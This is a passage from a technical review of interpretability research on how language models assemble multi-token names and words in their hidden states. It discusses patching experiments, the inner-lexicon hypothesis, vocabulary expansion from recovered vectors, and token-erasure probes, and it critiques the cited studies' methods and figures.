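The descriptions suggest that the decline after layer 5 occurs because the model starts describing the letter "x" in the target prompt, not because it loses the entity it has identified. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described a socialite at layers 5 and 6. At layer 7 the description was "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 it was "x is a placeholder".

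Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. It happens because the replacement changes the "x" position only from the chosen layer upwards. If the insertion is at layer 7, the hidden states at that position after layers 1 to 6 are still those for the letter "x".

The letter "x" doesn't affect the first new token, because the model predicts that token from the overwritten position itself. The token was a colon, as expected after a complete name. The model then processes the colon at a new position, where attention to the previous position reads the letter "x" in the first seven layers and the inserted state from layer 8 on. Every later token in the description has the same problem.

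Inserting the hidden state at a later layer leaves the "x" in more layers. The descriptions could therefore get worse from layer to layer even if the hidden states at "Hilton" represented Paris Hilton equally well in all of them, so the falling curve is not evidence that the model loses the entity.

The James Bond trace from Vicuna 13B shows the two sources mixing. At layer 10, the output was "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". The word "variable" must come from the placeholder, but the model could only have mentioned James Bond if the inserted state still contained information about him. This output would score 0 in the RougeL example above.

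Some names are not affected within the first ten layers. Vicuna's descriptions of "Queen Victoria" were still correct at layer 9, and in Pythia 12B "George Washington" and "Saturday Night Live" stayed recognizable through layer 10. Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't know why some models seem more susceptible and suggest testing other placeholders.

They present contamination as a possible cause of the decline but have not measured how much of the decline it explains. Other causes could contribute. Descriptions sometimes become longer or stranger without being wrong. At layer 10, for example, the "George Washington" output was a list of four presidents, which would lower its overlap with a short reference text. Hidden states also shift towards predicting the next token in later layers, though this should matter less in the first quarter of a 40-layer model.

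### Inserting at the first layer

Hussein and colleagues used the same target prompt but always inserted the hidden state at the first layer of the target run, whichever source layer it came from. This removes the letter "x" almost from the start, so it should greatly reduce contamination. They could therefore examine all 40 layers of a model instead of the first ten.

They also replaced word overlap with ratings from another language model, Google's PaLM 2. Given the name, the Wikipedia description and the generated description, PaLM 2 rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. A language model could link "the 007 novels" to James Bond.

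By this measure, the model typically resolved the names before layer 20, which is less precise than a peak at layer 5 but consistent with it. The layer varied with the kind of entity and the number of tokens in the name.

Inserting a state at the first layer also has drawbacks. A state from layer 15 may use different coordinates from those the first layers normally receive. It also passes a second time through the early layers, which seem to be the ones that join tokens. It remains unclear whether they complete the name during the target run.

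In an example from their conference slides, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at "Town" in "Cape Town" from layer 3 of Vicuna 13B and inserted it at layer 0, before the first block, in several prompts. With "Tell me a story about X", the model began a story about a girl in Cape Town. With a prompt for the latitude and longitude of X, it continued with "South Africa" and gave coordinates about 600 kilometres north of the city. The state was clearly enough to identify Cape Town, but other details in a description can be wrong even when the name is correctly identified.

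### Using a larger model to describe a smaller one

One model can describe a hidden state that another model produced. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took states from Vicuna 7B and inserted them into Vicuna 13B. The two models use vectors of different lengths, so the researchers first trained an affine map, as in the tuned lens, to convert the 7B states into 13B states.

They first tested whether such a conversion could work at all by having the larger model predict the smaller source model's next token. With the best combinations of layers, the two models' top tokens matched in up to about 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Insertions into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

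They then repeated the experiment with names. In a summary of the work, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the descriptions Vicuna 13B wrote from Vicuna 7B's states were closer to Wikipedia at almost every layer than those Vicuna 7B wrote from its own. This was true of both popular and rare names.

So some of the low scores in the 7B experiment came from the describing model, not from the states. The smaller model may have assembled a name correctly and then generated a poor description of it. But we can't take the larger model's text as a better account of the information stored in the smaller model. Vicuna 13B has presumably learned more about most subjects, and if a converted state merely identifies the right person, the larger model can supply the rest from its own training.

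The results for Pythia were the opposite. The 6.9B model described its own states better than the 12B model described its own, so moving states from the smaller model into the larger one helped less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the larger Pythia may do more to produce output and less to process its input. The successful Pythia traces in the table all come from the 12B model, so it can resolve well-known names. Its scores could also be lower because it has a weaker tendency to follow the target prompt's pattern.

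### Entities without a name

A text can also refer to someone without naming them. The phrase "the performer of Imagine" refers to John Lennon, but none of its tokens come from his name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used a description prompt to test whether a hidden state still comes to represent him.

The researchers built 82,020 queries from the Wikidata database, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer this example in two steps, a model would first identify the performer as John Lennon and then retrieve the name of his wife, Yoko Ono. The researchers examined the hidden state at "Imagine", the last token of the description, in six open models from 2023 and 2024.

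They changed the target prompt so that each entry repeats the subject's name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". This makes the model more likely to write the name of whatever the state represents, which is easier to check than a loose description. They inserted each source layer's state at every layer of the target run, generated three texts each time, and counted a source layer as successful if any of these texts was about Lennon.

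The table gives the share of queries where this worked at any source layer, and the average first layer where it worked. In the failed queries, the model could answer each step separately but not the two together.

| Model | Layers | Model answered the full query | Model failed the full query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 |
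| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 |

In all six models, the unnamed person first appeared in roughly the first third of the layers. That is a little later than most of the named entities in the Vicuna and Pythia traces, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Biran and colleagues could in many cases recover Lennon at the final "is" of the query too, but only several layers later (layer 15.3 on average in Llama 2 7B, compared with 8.9 at "Imagine"). As with ordinary names, the model seems to first identify the entity at the end of the words that refer to it.

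Biran and colleagues argue that failures occur partly because the model resolves the first step so late that too few layers remain for the second. The person did appear later in the failed queries in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

A further experiment supports this more directly. For each failed query, the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position in the same query, which gave the model more layers to process it. When they did this at the end of the description, at least one combination of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed queries. They tried many combinations and counted any success, so these figures are an estimate of what better timing could achieve, and the procedure is not a practical way to fix the errors.

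The same leniency affects the main result. In a 32-layer model, the procedure generates about 96 texts for every source layer and about 3,000 for every query, and a single text about Lennon is enough to count as a success. But chance could not easily explain where the successes occur, because random successes should be spread more evenly. In Llama 2 13B, most successes come from early source layers. A second group comes from late layers and appears almost only when the researchers insert the state after the final block, which is roughly what a vocabulary lens does.

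A more systematic error is possible. If a state represented only the song, the model might write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon. If the check accepts any text that contains his name, it would count this as a success even though the model had not yet incorporated "the performer of". Running the title alone through the same procedure would show how often this happens.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which reuses this setup, is more cautious about descriptions from the earliest layers. It warns that they can be noisy because the states contain too little context, and that a noisy text may mention the entity of interest by coincidence. The study therefore filters the generated texts by sentence similarity and reports results with and without the filter.

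## Do models know words that their tokenizer does not?

Ordinary words make the joining of tokens easier to test than names do, because researchers can simply check whether the model arrives at the right word. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, ran a series of these tests, mainly on Llama 2 7B. They conclude that language models have an inner lexicon, a set of words that they treat as units, including many that the tokenizer always splits. (Feucht and colleagues arrived at a similar idea, an "implicit vocabulary", from the way traces of the original tokens fade.)

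### Words and nonwords

The first test checks whether hidden states differ between a real word and a meaningless string of tokens. The researchers took 10,000 English words from the Gutenberg corpus of books. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits 53% of them into two tokens, 37% into three and the rest into four. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position, so the "ing" of "directing" could only end a nonword. Otherwise, a probe could have identified nonwords by their misplaced endings.

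The probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier that labelled each test item based on the labels of the four training items with the closest last-token hidden states. It has no weights to train, so it can only succeed if words and nonwords already lie in different regions of the hidden-state space. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Three other open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, showed a similar trend.

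Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was only registering that certain tokens often follow each other. They took words with three or more tokens and ran the probe at the second-to-last one. In "unhappiness" (un, h, appiness) that is "h", where the model has already processed two consecutive tokens of a real word. If seeing tokens that often occur together were enough, the probe should do well there too, but it reached only 61%.

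The control rules out the simplest version of the objection, because most of the signal appears only when the word is complete. However, less information is available at the second-to-last position, since the first two tokens of a nonword may well be a plausible start to a real word. The model could also be recognizing the complete sequence as a common one, though that may be a large part of having a word in a lexicon.

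The probe's errors suggest that it responds partly to how word-like a string is. It classified rare words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords, and "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as words. Even a perfect score would not show which word the model has recognized, so the next tests check for the word itself.

### Splitting words that have their own token

Kaplan and colleagues first tested words that are single tokens, because each already has a vector to compare against. "Cats" is one token in Llama 2, but they gave the model "ca" and "ts" instead. The tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so "cats" would hardly ever have appeared in this form during training. If the model joins the pieces anyway, the hidden state at "ts" should come to resemble the vector for "cats".

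They did this with words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut each single-token word of more than three letters at random into two to five pieces and put the preceding 100 tokens of the article in front. At each layer, they compared the hidden state $h$ at the last piece with the input embedding $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The reading is the best match:

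$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; e_t \cdot h$$

This version of the logit lens identifies the current word instead of the next one. The original word was the best match more than 80% of the time at around layer 15, and 93.2% of the words were the best match in at least one layer. Removing the 100 tokens of context lowered the results only slightly, so the model was not mainly guessing the word from the preceding text.

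The model may join the pieces before layer 15 but at first represent the word in different coordinates. This lens can identify the word only once the hidden state lines up with the input embeddings.

The researchers then introduced misspellings by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. "Development" might become "develpoment", which the tokenizer cuts into de, vel, p and oment. The lens recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best single layer, and 66% of the time in at least one layer. A random error will often produce a token sequence that the model has rarely or never seen, although common misspellings do occur in training text.

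A good match in one layer doesn't guarantee that the model goes on to use the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split single-token words in twelve models and compared the hidden states of the split and intact words near the end of the network. They call the cosine similarity between the two states canonicity. In Llama 2 7B, it was 0.94 for "folder" split into "fo" and "lder", but only 0.51 for "food" split into "fo" and "od". The model's top choice of next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

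Oddly, the model handled a split of "advanced" that ignores the word's grammar but failed on one that follows it. After "ad" and "vanced", it predicted almost the same continuations as after the intact word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently taking "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

### Repeating a word from one hidden state

Words that the tokenizer actually splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used the repetition prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They ran the model on a split word in its original context, took the hidden state at the word's last token, and inserted it as the input vector for X. To repeat "unhappiness", Llama 2 had to write all three tokens from this one vector, although it had never received such a vector as input in training.

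With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word in 64% of cases. It repeated 77.4% of the words from at least one layer and the other 22.6% from none. The share was higher in Llama 3 8B and Yi 6B.

A model can repeat a name without knowing the facts that a description requires, but it has to reproduce the exact spelling. A description can succeed without containing any part of the name.

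Meaning and spelling seem to be partly separate inside the model. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied two sets of attention heads in Llama 2 7B, one that copies the meaning of words and one that copies their literal tokens. They transformed hidden states with the weights of the first set and then did arithmetic on the results, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. With the second set, the arithmetic worked on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. A hidden state could therefore contain enough information to describe a word but not to spell it, or the reverse.

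The model might also repeat a word correctly without treating it as a unit. The hidden state might hold only a record of the separate tokens, which the model then copies out. The Entity Lens of Morand and colleagues is some evidence against this, since it reproduced names far more often than random token sequences. But that lens relied on trained vectors, so running the plain repetition prompt on the shuffled nonwords would be a more direct check.

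### Why a known word can fail the test

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon. Some of them probably are, but the procedure could also fail on words that the model handles well.

A word counts as repeated only if the model writes every token in the right order, so longer words have more chances to go wrong. At 90% accuracy per token, the model would repeat 81% of two-token words but only 43% of eight-token words, even if it had joined the pieces of both equally well. The inserted vector also comes from a middle layer but enters at the input, where the model uses different coordinates.

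The results also depend on how the model tends to generate text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used a similar prompt on four sizes of Qwen3.5, a model family from 2026. Larger models generally yielded more usable vocabulary, but the 4-billion-parameter version was an exception. The researchers suspect that its tendency to write out its reasoning first interfered with the repetition.

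A model can also pick up what a text is about without being able to spell its words. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models English text split into single characters. The versions without instruction training wrote badly misspelled answers. When one prompt mentioned having guests over and asked for a recipe, the answer began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on to talk about guests at home. This model had evidently recognized the topic, but it would have failed any test that required exact spelling.

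### Turning hidden states into vocabulary entries

If the recovered vectors stand for words, a model should be able to use them in ordinary text in place of the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding words that the tokenizer splits to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary. Each new word needs an input embedding so the model can read it and a row in the unembedding matrix so the model can predict it.

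They first used a repetition prompt ("x x x x", with the vector in place of x) to find the earliest layer $\ell$ from which the model could reproduce the word, and kept the hidden state $r$ from that layer. They excluded words that the model never reproduced.

The second step converts $r$ into the coordinates of the embeddings. The researchers ran each existing token $t$ through the model by itself, recorded its hidden state $h_\ell(t)$, and looked for the matrix that best maps these states to the known embeddings:

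$$T_{\ell,E} = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{t} \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } T^\top T = I$$

The condition on the right allows $T$ to rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. Applying $T$ to $r$, with some rescaling, gives a first version of the new embedding, $\hat{e}$. A second matrix gives the unembedding row $\hat{u}$ in the same way. The new words are not used to fit either matrix.

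The third step does involve training. The final vectors are

$$e = \hat{e} + W_E \hat{e}, \qquad u = \hat{u} + W_U \hat{u}$$

where the refinement matrices $W_E$ and $W_U$ start at zero. The researchers trained them for up to 30 minutes on one GPU and kept the rest of the model fixed. (The main text of the paper gives the amount of training data as 20 million tokens, but a footnote mentions 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which is about 5 million.) They call the method finetuning-free because the model's existing weights don't change, but the results below come after this extra training.

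For comparison, they also built new entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's tokens, then followed the same procedure. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct. The first two result columns cover only the places where a newly added word comes next, and the last covers the whole text.

| Text | Vocabulary | New entry | New entry or old first token | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
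| WikiText-103 | Original | – | 0.322 | 0.522 |
| | Averaged embeddings | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.473 |
| | Recovered vectors | 0.171 | 0.284 | 0.519 |
| PubMed abstracts | Original | – | 0.280 | 0.517 |
| | Averaged embeddings | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.479 |
| | Recovered vectors | 0.180 | 0.259 | 0.511 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | Original | – | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| | Averaged embeddings | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.211 |
| | Recovered vectors | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.532 |

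The recovered vectors did better than the averages on all three kinds of text and barely affected accuracy overall. The expanded model's accuracy of 0.171 on new entries reflects a harder task than the original model's 0.322, because it had to choose the whole word at once, while the original model only had to predict the word's first token, which many other words may share. On WikiText-103, the expanded model also often still predicted the old first token, which accounts for the gap between 0.171 and 0.284. In Arabic it almost always used the new entry instead.

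Averages are a weak starting point because the tokens of a word need not contain its meaning. *Token Distillation* (2025), which proposes another way to create embeddings for new tokens, gives the example of "palatable", split into "pal", "at" and "able". An average also ignores order. In Arabic script, which usually omits short vowels, "he wrote" is written k-t-b and "she wept" is written b-k-t. If the tokenizer splits both into single letters, they get the same average, and no refinement matrix can separate them.

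This may explain part of the large gap in Arabic. The training could also have contributed, because only about 700 Arabic words entered the vocabulary and Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. A matrix of that size could in principle send each of the 700 vectors wherever the training required. This objection applies less to the result on WikiText-103, which had about 10,100 new words.

The Arabic words were also a small selection. The researchers tried 4,400 words that each appeared at least 50 times in the test text, and only 16% passed the repetition test, compared with over 70% on WikiText-103. They suggest that many Arabic words are not in the model's inner lexicon. Llama 2 probably did learn fewer Arabic words, but it also had to write more tokens to repeat each one, so the gap between the two rates doesn't reflect vocabulary alone.

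The new entries shortened the texts by 10.5% on WikiText-103, 13.5% on PubMed and 14.5% in Arabic. Since the candidate words came from the test texts, the savings on other texts could be smaller.

### Newer models and more languages

Shorter sequences matter most in languages that tokenizers split into many tokens. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a model family from 2025, uses more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English to encode the same content, and about ten times as many for Odia, a language of eastern India. Mehta and colleagues tried vocabulary expansion in fourteen languages, mainly on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and tested the results on topic classification and reading comprehension.

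In most languages with non-Latin scripts, the recovered vectors worked better than all the alternatives, by around 20 points in several cases. They did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori, presumably because its hidden states for words in those languages are weak.

In languages with Latin script, averaged embeddings did best, the opposite of what Kaplan and colleagues found for English. Mehta and colleagues tested text classification and question answering, which mainly require the model to read the new entries, while Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model would predict them. Mehta and colleagues also went on to train the embeddings themselves rather than a shared refinement matrix, which could make the initial embeddings matter less.

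The researchers also compared ways of choosing which words to add. Words that had passed the repetition test gave a better balance between accuracy and text length than entries chosen by frequency, even when they built the vectors for both by averaging. So the test identifies words that are useful to the model for some reason other than the vectors the test produces.

The same prompt worked on fragments of words. The Qwen3 tokenizer splits "Layla" into L, ay and la. The model could repeat "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" after the first layer, and the full name from the state at "la" after the fifth. Mehta and colleagues found such intermediate steps in several languages, and adding the fragments gave them two to three times as many new entries. They conclude that the inner lexicon is "compositional" rather than a simple division into words and non-words.

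If non-word fragments can pass the repetition test, passing it shows that the model has joined some tokens, but not that it recognizes the result as a word.

### Whole texts in unusual tokens

Zheng and colleagues ran a harsher test than splitting one word in a normal sentence. They split entire English prompts from 20 benchmarks, either at random or into single characters, and gave them to three instruction-tuned open models from 2024. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

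The models could do this by rebuilding words from the letters or by using the letters more directly. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the rebuilt words in three models from 2024. They also used a lens with input embeddings, and counted a normal token as recovered if it appeared among the top five readings at any position in the text. At the best layer, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the tokens were recovered, depending on the model and benchmark.

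The recovery rate alone doesn't explain how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen2.5 7B recovered just over half of the tokens and lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy on the four benchmarks. Llama 3.2 3B recovered more, between 56% and 71%, but lost 31 to 36 points.

To find out whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For a word with output embedding $w_t$, they changed each hidden state $h$ at the word's letters, from a chosen layer to the end of the network:

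$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle \, w_t$$

The experiment removes the part of the model's state that points towards the word. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers, where words first become readable, and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in the early layers, but removing them caused much of the drop. However, starting earlier also alters more layers, which could reduce accuracy whichever direction is removed. The experiment supports the view that models rebuild words and rely on them, but the timing is less certain.

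The tokenizer already has these words, so this is evidence that models can reconstruct their normal tokens, not that they know additional words.

The ability is also weaker outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered performance by an average of 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. English was comparatively stable, and the losses were greater in languages that the tokenizer already splits into smaller pieces. Those languages also tend to have less training text, so the smaller pieces may not be the cause. Perhaps a model learns to join the pieces of a word only after seeing the word often enough.

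### A stored list or a way of composing

The term "lexicon" suggests a dictionary in which the model looks up each word from its tokens. Alternatively, the model could have a general skill of working out words from their pieces, with no stored entries. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because a stored table would cover only the combinations in the training data.

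The split words support them. "Ca" plus "ts" should almost never occur in training for "cats", so a list indexed by exact token sequences would have no entry for it. But a list that allowed approximate matches could still work, and the misspelling results fit that idea quite well.

A simple probe can tell the hidden states of words from those of nonwords 89% of the time, so the model must have retained something about which combinations of tokens are words. A general skill at combining tokens would not explain this, because it would combine "non" and "with" as readily as "non" and "sense". Nor could a general rule derive the meaning of "palatable" from "pal", "at" and "able".

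Peng and colleagues looked for signs of composition in six models from 2023 and 2024. They took 3,432 single-token words that also split into two known tokens, such as "limit", which splits into "li" and "mit". They ran the two tokens through the model separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted a rotation to line up the sums with the vectors of the whole words. They then checked whether the aligned sums for words not used in the fitting were closest to the vectors of the correct words.

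In Gemma 2 9B and Aya Expanse 8B, the sums matched well through most of the network. In Llama 3 and 3.1, they matched only moderately at the embedding stage and hardly at all after that. When the two tokens went through the model together, the Llama models also matched well in their middle layers. Peng and colleagues think this may indicate more memorization in Llama, but the cause could equally be a more complicated kind of composition that needs both tokens at once.

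In all six models, words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched better than root words such as "progress", as we would expect if models build predictable words from their parts and store more about the rest. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) gives further evidence that models build predictable words this way. It shows that adding a fixed offset to the embedding of "walk" gives a vector that works as "walked", and that similar offsets cover many other word forms. By building such forms from their base words, Reif and colleagues could cut the vocabulary by up to 10% and also cover some words that it lacked.

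Busigin and Pinter's argument against lookup is less convincing. They multiplied the output of an early MLP block by factors from 0 to 4 while Llama 2 7B processed split words. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, and then declined. Because there was no sudden step, they conclude that the block does not retrieve discrete entries. But if the block had retrieved a stored vector, gradually strengthening that vector would also move the hidden state gradually towards the word. The result shows that later layers respond smoothly to the block's output, but not how the block produces it.

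Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has a dictionary with one entry per word, and most of the evidence for composition is compatible with the weaker claim.

Newly coined words could help to separate the two accounts. A model that composes should be able to repeat a sensible new word, such as an unfamiliar combination of a known verb and a known ending, from a single hidden state, but should do worse on shuffled nonwords. A model that depends on stored entries should do badly on both. As Busigin and Pinter point out, rare words, technical terms and names have no single-token form to serve as a reference, so it remains unknown whether models join their tokens in the same way as "fo" and "lder". To find out, researchers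 would need a measure other than canonicity.

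## What happens to the original tokens once a word has formed?

Rare words and names have no single-token form to compare with, but researchers can track their tokens instead. As the hidden state at "Wars" comes to represent *Star Wars*, it may or may not keep a record of the tokens "Star" and "Wars". In two Llama models from 2023 and 2024, Feucht and colleagues found that both tokens became much harder to read from such states by about layer 10. They called this effect token erasure, and it was the opposite of what they had expected.

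### Probing for nearby tokens

Their probe is a linear classifier that takes the hidden state at position $t$ and predicts which token from the model's whole vocabulary is at position $t+i$. It predicts the current token when $i=0$, the previous one when $i=-1$ and the next one when $i=1$.

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at each offset from −3 to 1, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile. They also trained probes on the embeddings and the network's final output, which makes 170 probes for each model.

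Training a separate probe for each layer avoids one problem with vocabulary lenses, which can fail when a layer stores everything in rotated coordinates. A probe trained on that layer learns the rotation, so a drop in accuracy that occurs only at certain tokens must have another cause.

The first test used CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". The researchers kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3) and ran the probes at the last token of each subject. The second test used multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles, 80,606 for Llama 2 and 91,935 for Llama 3.

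### Where the readings fail

Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, but not at other tokens in the same prompts. The same pattern appeared for multi-token words and for names that a text-processing program had identified in Wikipedia articles. The drop occurs in roughly the layers where Geva and colleagues had found subject enrichment.

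Even on ordinary text from the Pile, the probes gradually become less accurate at identifying the current and previous tokens in later layers, while their accuracy for the next token rises. The decline is much steeper at the last tokens of words and names. The first and middle tokens of subjects show a milder version of this.

The probes could read the previous token nearly 100% of the time for one-token subjects, but lost it for two- and three-token subjects. So the loss seems to depend on whether the previous token belongs to the name, not just on whether the probed token ends a subject.

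However, the token before a one-token subject is often a common word such as "of" or "in", which appears many times in the probe's training data. "Star" is rarer, so the probe's prediction for it may be easier to disrupt. The probes do identify rarer tokens like "Star" in the earliest layers, so rarity can't explain the whole drop, but it could make the drop look steeper.

Feucht and colleagues also checked whether their training text contained too few names. They counted how often the token sequences in the test appeared in that text, and the median count was zero for both subjects and other sequences. The effect remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that did appear often.

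The results for words are harder to interpret because the researchers defined words by splitting the articles at white space. This leaves punctuation attached, so "together," counts as a multi-token word whose last token is a comma. The 80,606 multi-token words must contain at least 161,000 of the articles' roughly 256,000 tokens. Many of these words are probably single-token words followed by punctuation, or numbers, which Llama 2 splits into digits. The results for subjects and names don't depend on this definition.

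### The erasure score

If tokens fade when a model joins them, the fading might reveal which sequences the model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues turned this idea into a score. They first measure how much the probe's probability for the correct token drops between layers 1 and 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(t+i) - P^{(9)}(t+i)$$

Here $P^{(\ell)}(t+i)$ is the probability that the layer $\ell$ probe, reading the hidden state at position $t$, gives to the token that really stands at $t+i$. (They number the layers from zero.) For a sequence of $n$ tokens that starts at position $p$ and ends at position $q$, the erasure score is

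$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

At each position in the sequence, the score uses the drops for the two preceding tokens, $\delta(t,-1)$ and $\delta(t,-2)$. It adds $D_{\text{in}}$, the sum of these drops for tokens inside the sequence, and subtracts $D_{\text{out}}$, the sum for tokens before it. The score also includes $\delta(q,0)$, the drop for the last token's own identity. Dividing by $2n+1$, the number of terms, makes the score an average.

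The example below uses "Star Wars" in the text "loved the movie Star Wars". It treats each word as one token, and its probabilities are invented.

| Position read | Token to identify | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| Wars | Star | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| Wars | movie | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Star | movie | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
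| Star | the | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.20, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.24. For "Wars" alone, "Star" is outside the sequence and its drop counts against the score, so the score is (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.10)/3, or about −0.03. For "movie Star Wars", the drops for "movie" count toward the score, but the total is divided by 7. If nothing changes at the position of "movie", the score is 1.50/7, or about 0.21. "Star Wars" has the highest score of the three, as intended.

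The formula also favours longer sequences. In a sequence of two or more tokens, $2n-2$ of the $2n+1$ terms concern tokens inside it. These terms can contribute at most 0.40 for two tokens, 0.57 for three and 0.82 for eight, even if the probes lose those tokens completely.

Some published scores are higher than these limits. In the list for Llama 2 on Pile text, the two-token word "storm" has a score of 0.716. If the researchers used the formula as printed, at least 0.316 of that must come from tokens before "storm" that became easier to read between layers 1 and 9. A high score therefore doesn't always mean strong erasure.

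### Cutting documents into units

To find the units in a document, the procedure scores every possible run of tokens, from single tokens up to the whole text. An article of 500 tokens has about 125,000 such runs. The procedure then accepts the highest-scoring run, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with it, and so on until the accepted runs cover the document.

In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring multi-token runs for Llama 2 were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), followed by "low bass" and "flat ninths,". The procedure missed "compositions", "improvisations" and "dissonances", which the tokenizer also splits. The lowest-scoring runs it selected included ", and fast whole" (0.016).

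Feucht and colleagues segmented 500 documents from each source, kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once, and averaged their scores. They checked how many of these sequences were multi-token words or names. In the table, recall is the share of the documents' multi-token words that the procedure recovered.

| Model | Text | Sequences | Words | Names | Recall (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
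| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 30.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| | Pile | 1,658 | 29.6% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 892 | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Pile | 819 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

They report that 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences from Wikipedia are words or names. This is the sum of 30.6% and 14.3%, so it may count some sequences twice. For example, "Kuwait" takes four tokens and is both a word and a name. The true share is between 30.6% and 44.9%.

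Recall for names was just as low, at 1.8% or less. This is partly because the procedure drops any sequence it finds only once, and many rare words will occur only once in 500 documents. But it also misses many words that are easy to spot in the text, as the Monk passage shows.

When the researchers compared layer 1 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9, recall fell to 0.3% or less, though the share of words among the recovered sequences hardly changed. They don't explain why recall was at least five times higher with layer 9.

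### Why does Llama 3 yield so few words?

Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 forms different units. Its vocabulary is four times as large, so more words are already single tokens, and the units it still has to form may be longer phrases and pieces of code. The recovered sequences include "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and "thank you for your understanding", which a model could plausibly treat as stock phrases.

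The paper's own probe results count against this explanation. They showed token erasure at the last tokens of multi-token words in Llama 3 too, so the model still seems to join words from pieces. A score that detects erasure should therefore have found far more of these words than it did.

The two models' results on the same article also suggest that the score is a weak measure. For a text about an Australian Paralympic swimmer, the highest-scoring sequence was "Australian Institute" with Llama 2 and "After the Games she commented" with Llama 3, the latter including the full stop before it and the quotation mark after it. A model has no obvious reason to store that second sequence as a unit. Other high-scoring sequences for Llama 3 include "order of the NK".

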